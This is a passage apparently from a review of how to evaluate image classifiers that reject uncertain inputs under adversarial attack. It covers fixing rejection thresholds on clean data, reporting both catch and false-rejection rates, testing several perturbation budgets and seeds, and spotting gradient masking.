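The same mistake can occur in a metric, even without any training. Coverage at 5% risk, for instance, uses the threshold that gives a 5% error rate on the test images. If those images are attacked, setting the threshold requires their labels, which a real system would not have.

Suppose a system chooses its threshold on 1,000 clean images, where it accepts 800 and misclassifies 40 of those, an error rate of 5%. Under attack, it accepts 600 images at the same threshold and misclassifies 150 of them, an error rate of 25%. A tester who chooses a new threshold after the attack might accept only 200 images, with ten errors, and report 20% coverage at 5% risk. But the deployed system would still use the old threshold and misclassify a quarter of the images it accepts.

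The threshold for rejecting an image should come from a separate set of clean images and stay fixed during the attack. Tests of a detector should report both the share of attacked images it catches and the share of clean images it wrongly rejects. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, lists reporting both rates among Carlini and Wagner's recommendations, along with using strong attacks and datasets other than MNIST.

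### A single budget or random seed

Testing at only one perturbation budget can give the wrong ranking of networks. Xu2023Exploring, for example, went from the best of six robust networks at recognising unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes to the worst once the budget reached 4/255. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* reports accuracy and AUGRC at six budgets from 0 to 8/255, but only for a 20-step PGD attack on the label. Carlini and Wagner avoided choosing a budget by measuring the smallest perturbation that their attack needed. The same approach would work for uncertainty, for example by measuring the smallest perturbation that moves an image across the rejection threshold.

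Retraining the same network with a different random seed can also change the result. With the AugMix augmentation, TRADES averaged 47.7% accuracy under AutoAttack over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points, while AT averaged 52.2% with a standard deviation of 0.2. Testing only one seed could have made TRADES look about as robust as AT or much less robust.

Large variation between seeds can also point to a problem with the attack. TRADES-AWP with AugMix was 60.3% accurate under PGD-100 but only 52.4% accurate under AutoAttack, and both results varied by about three points between seeds. This gap of about eight points between the attacks shrank to three or four with basic augmentation and with Cutout. At least one of the three AugMix networks may have masked gradients, which make PGD less effective. Separate results for each seed would help to show whether this happened.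 If it did, a PGD-based uncertainty attack would probably underestimate the damage to that network too.
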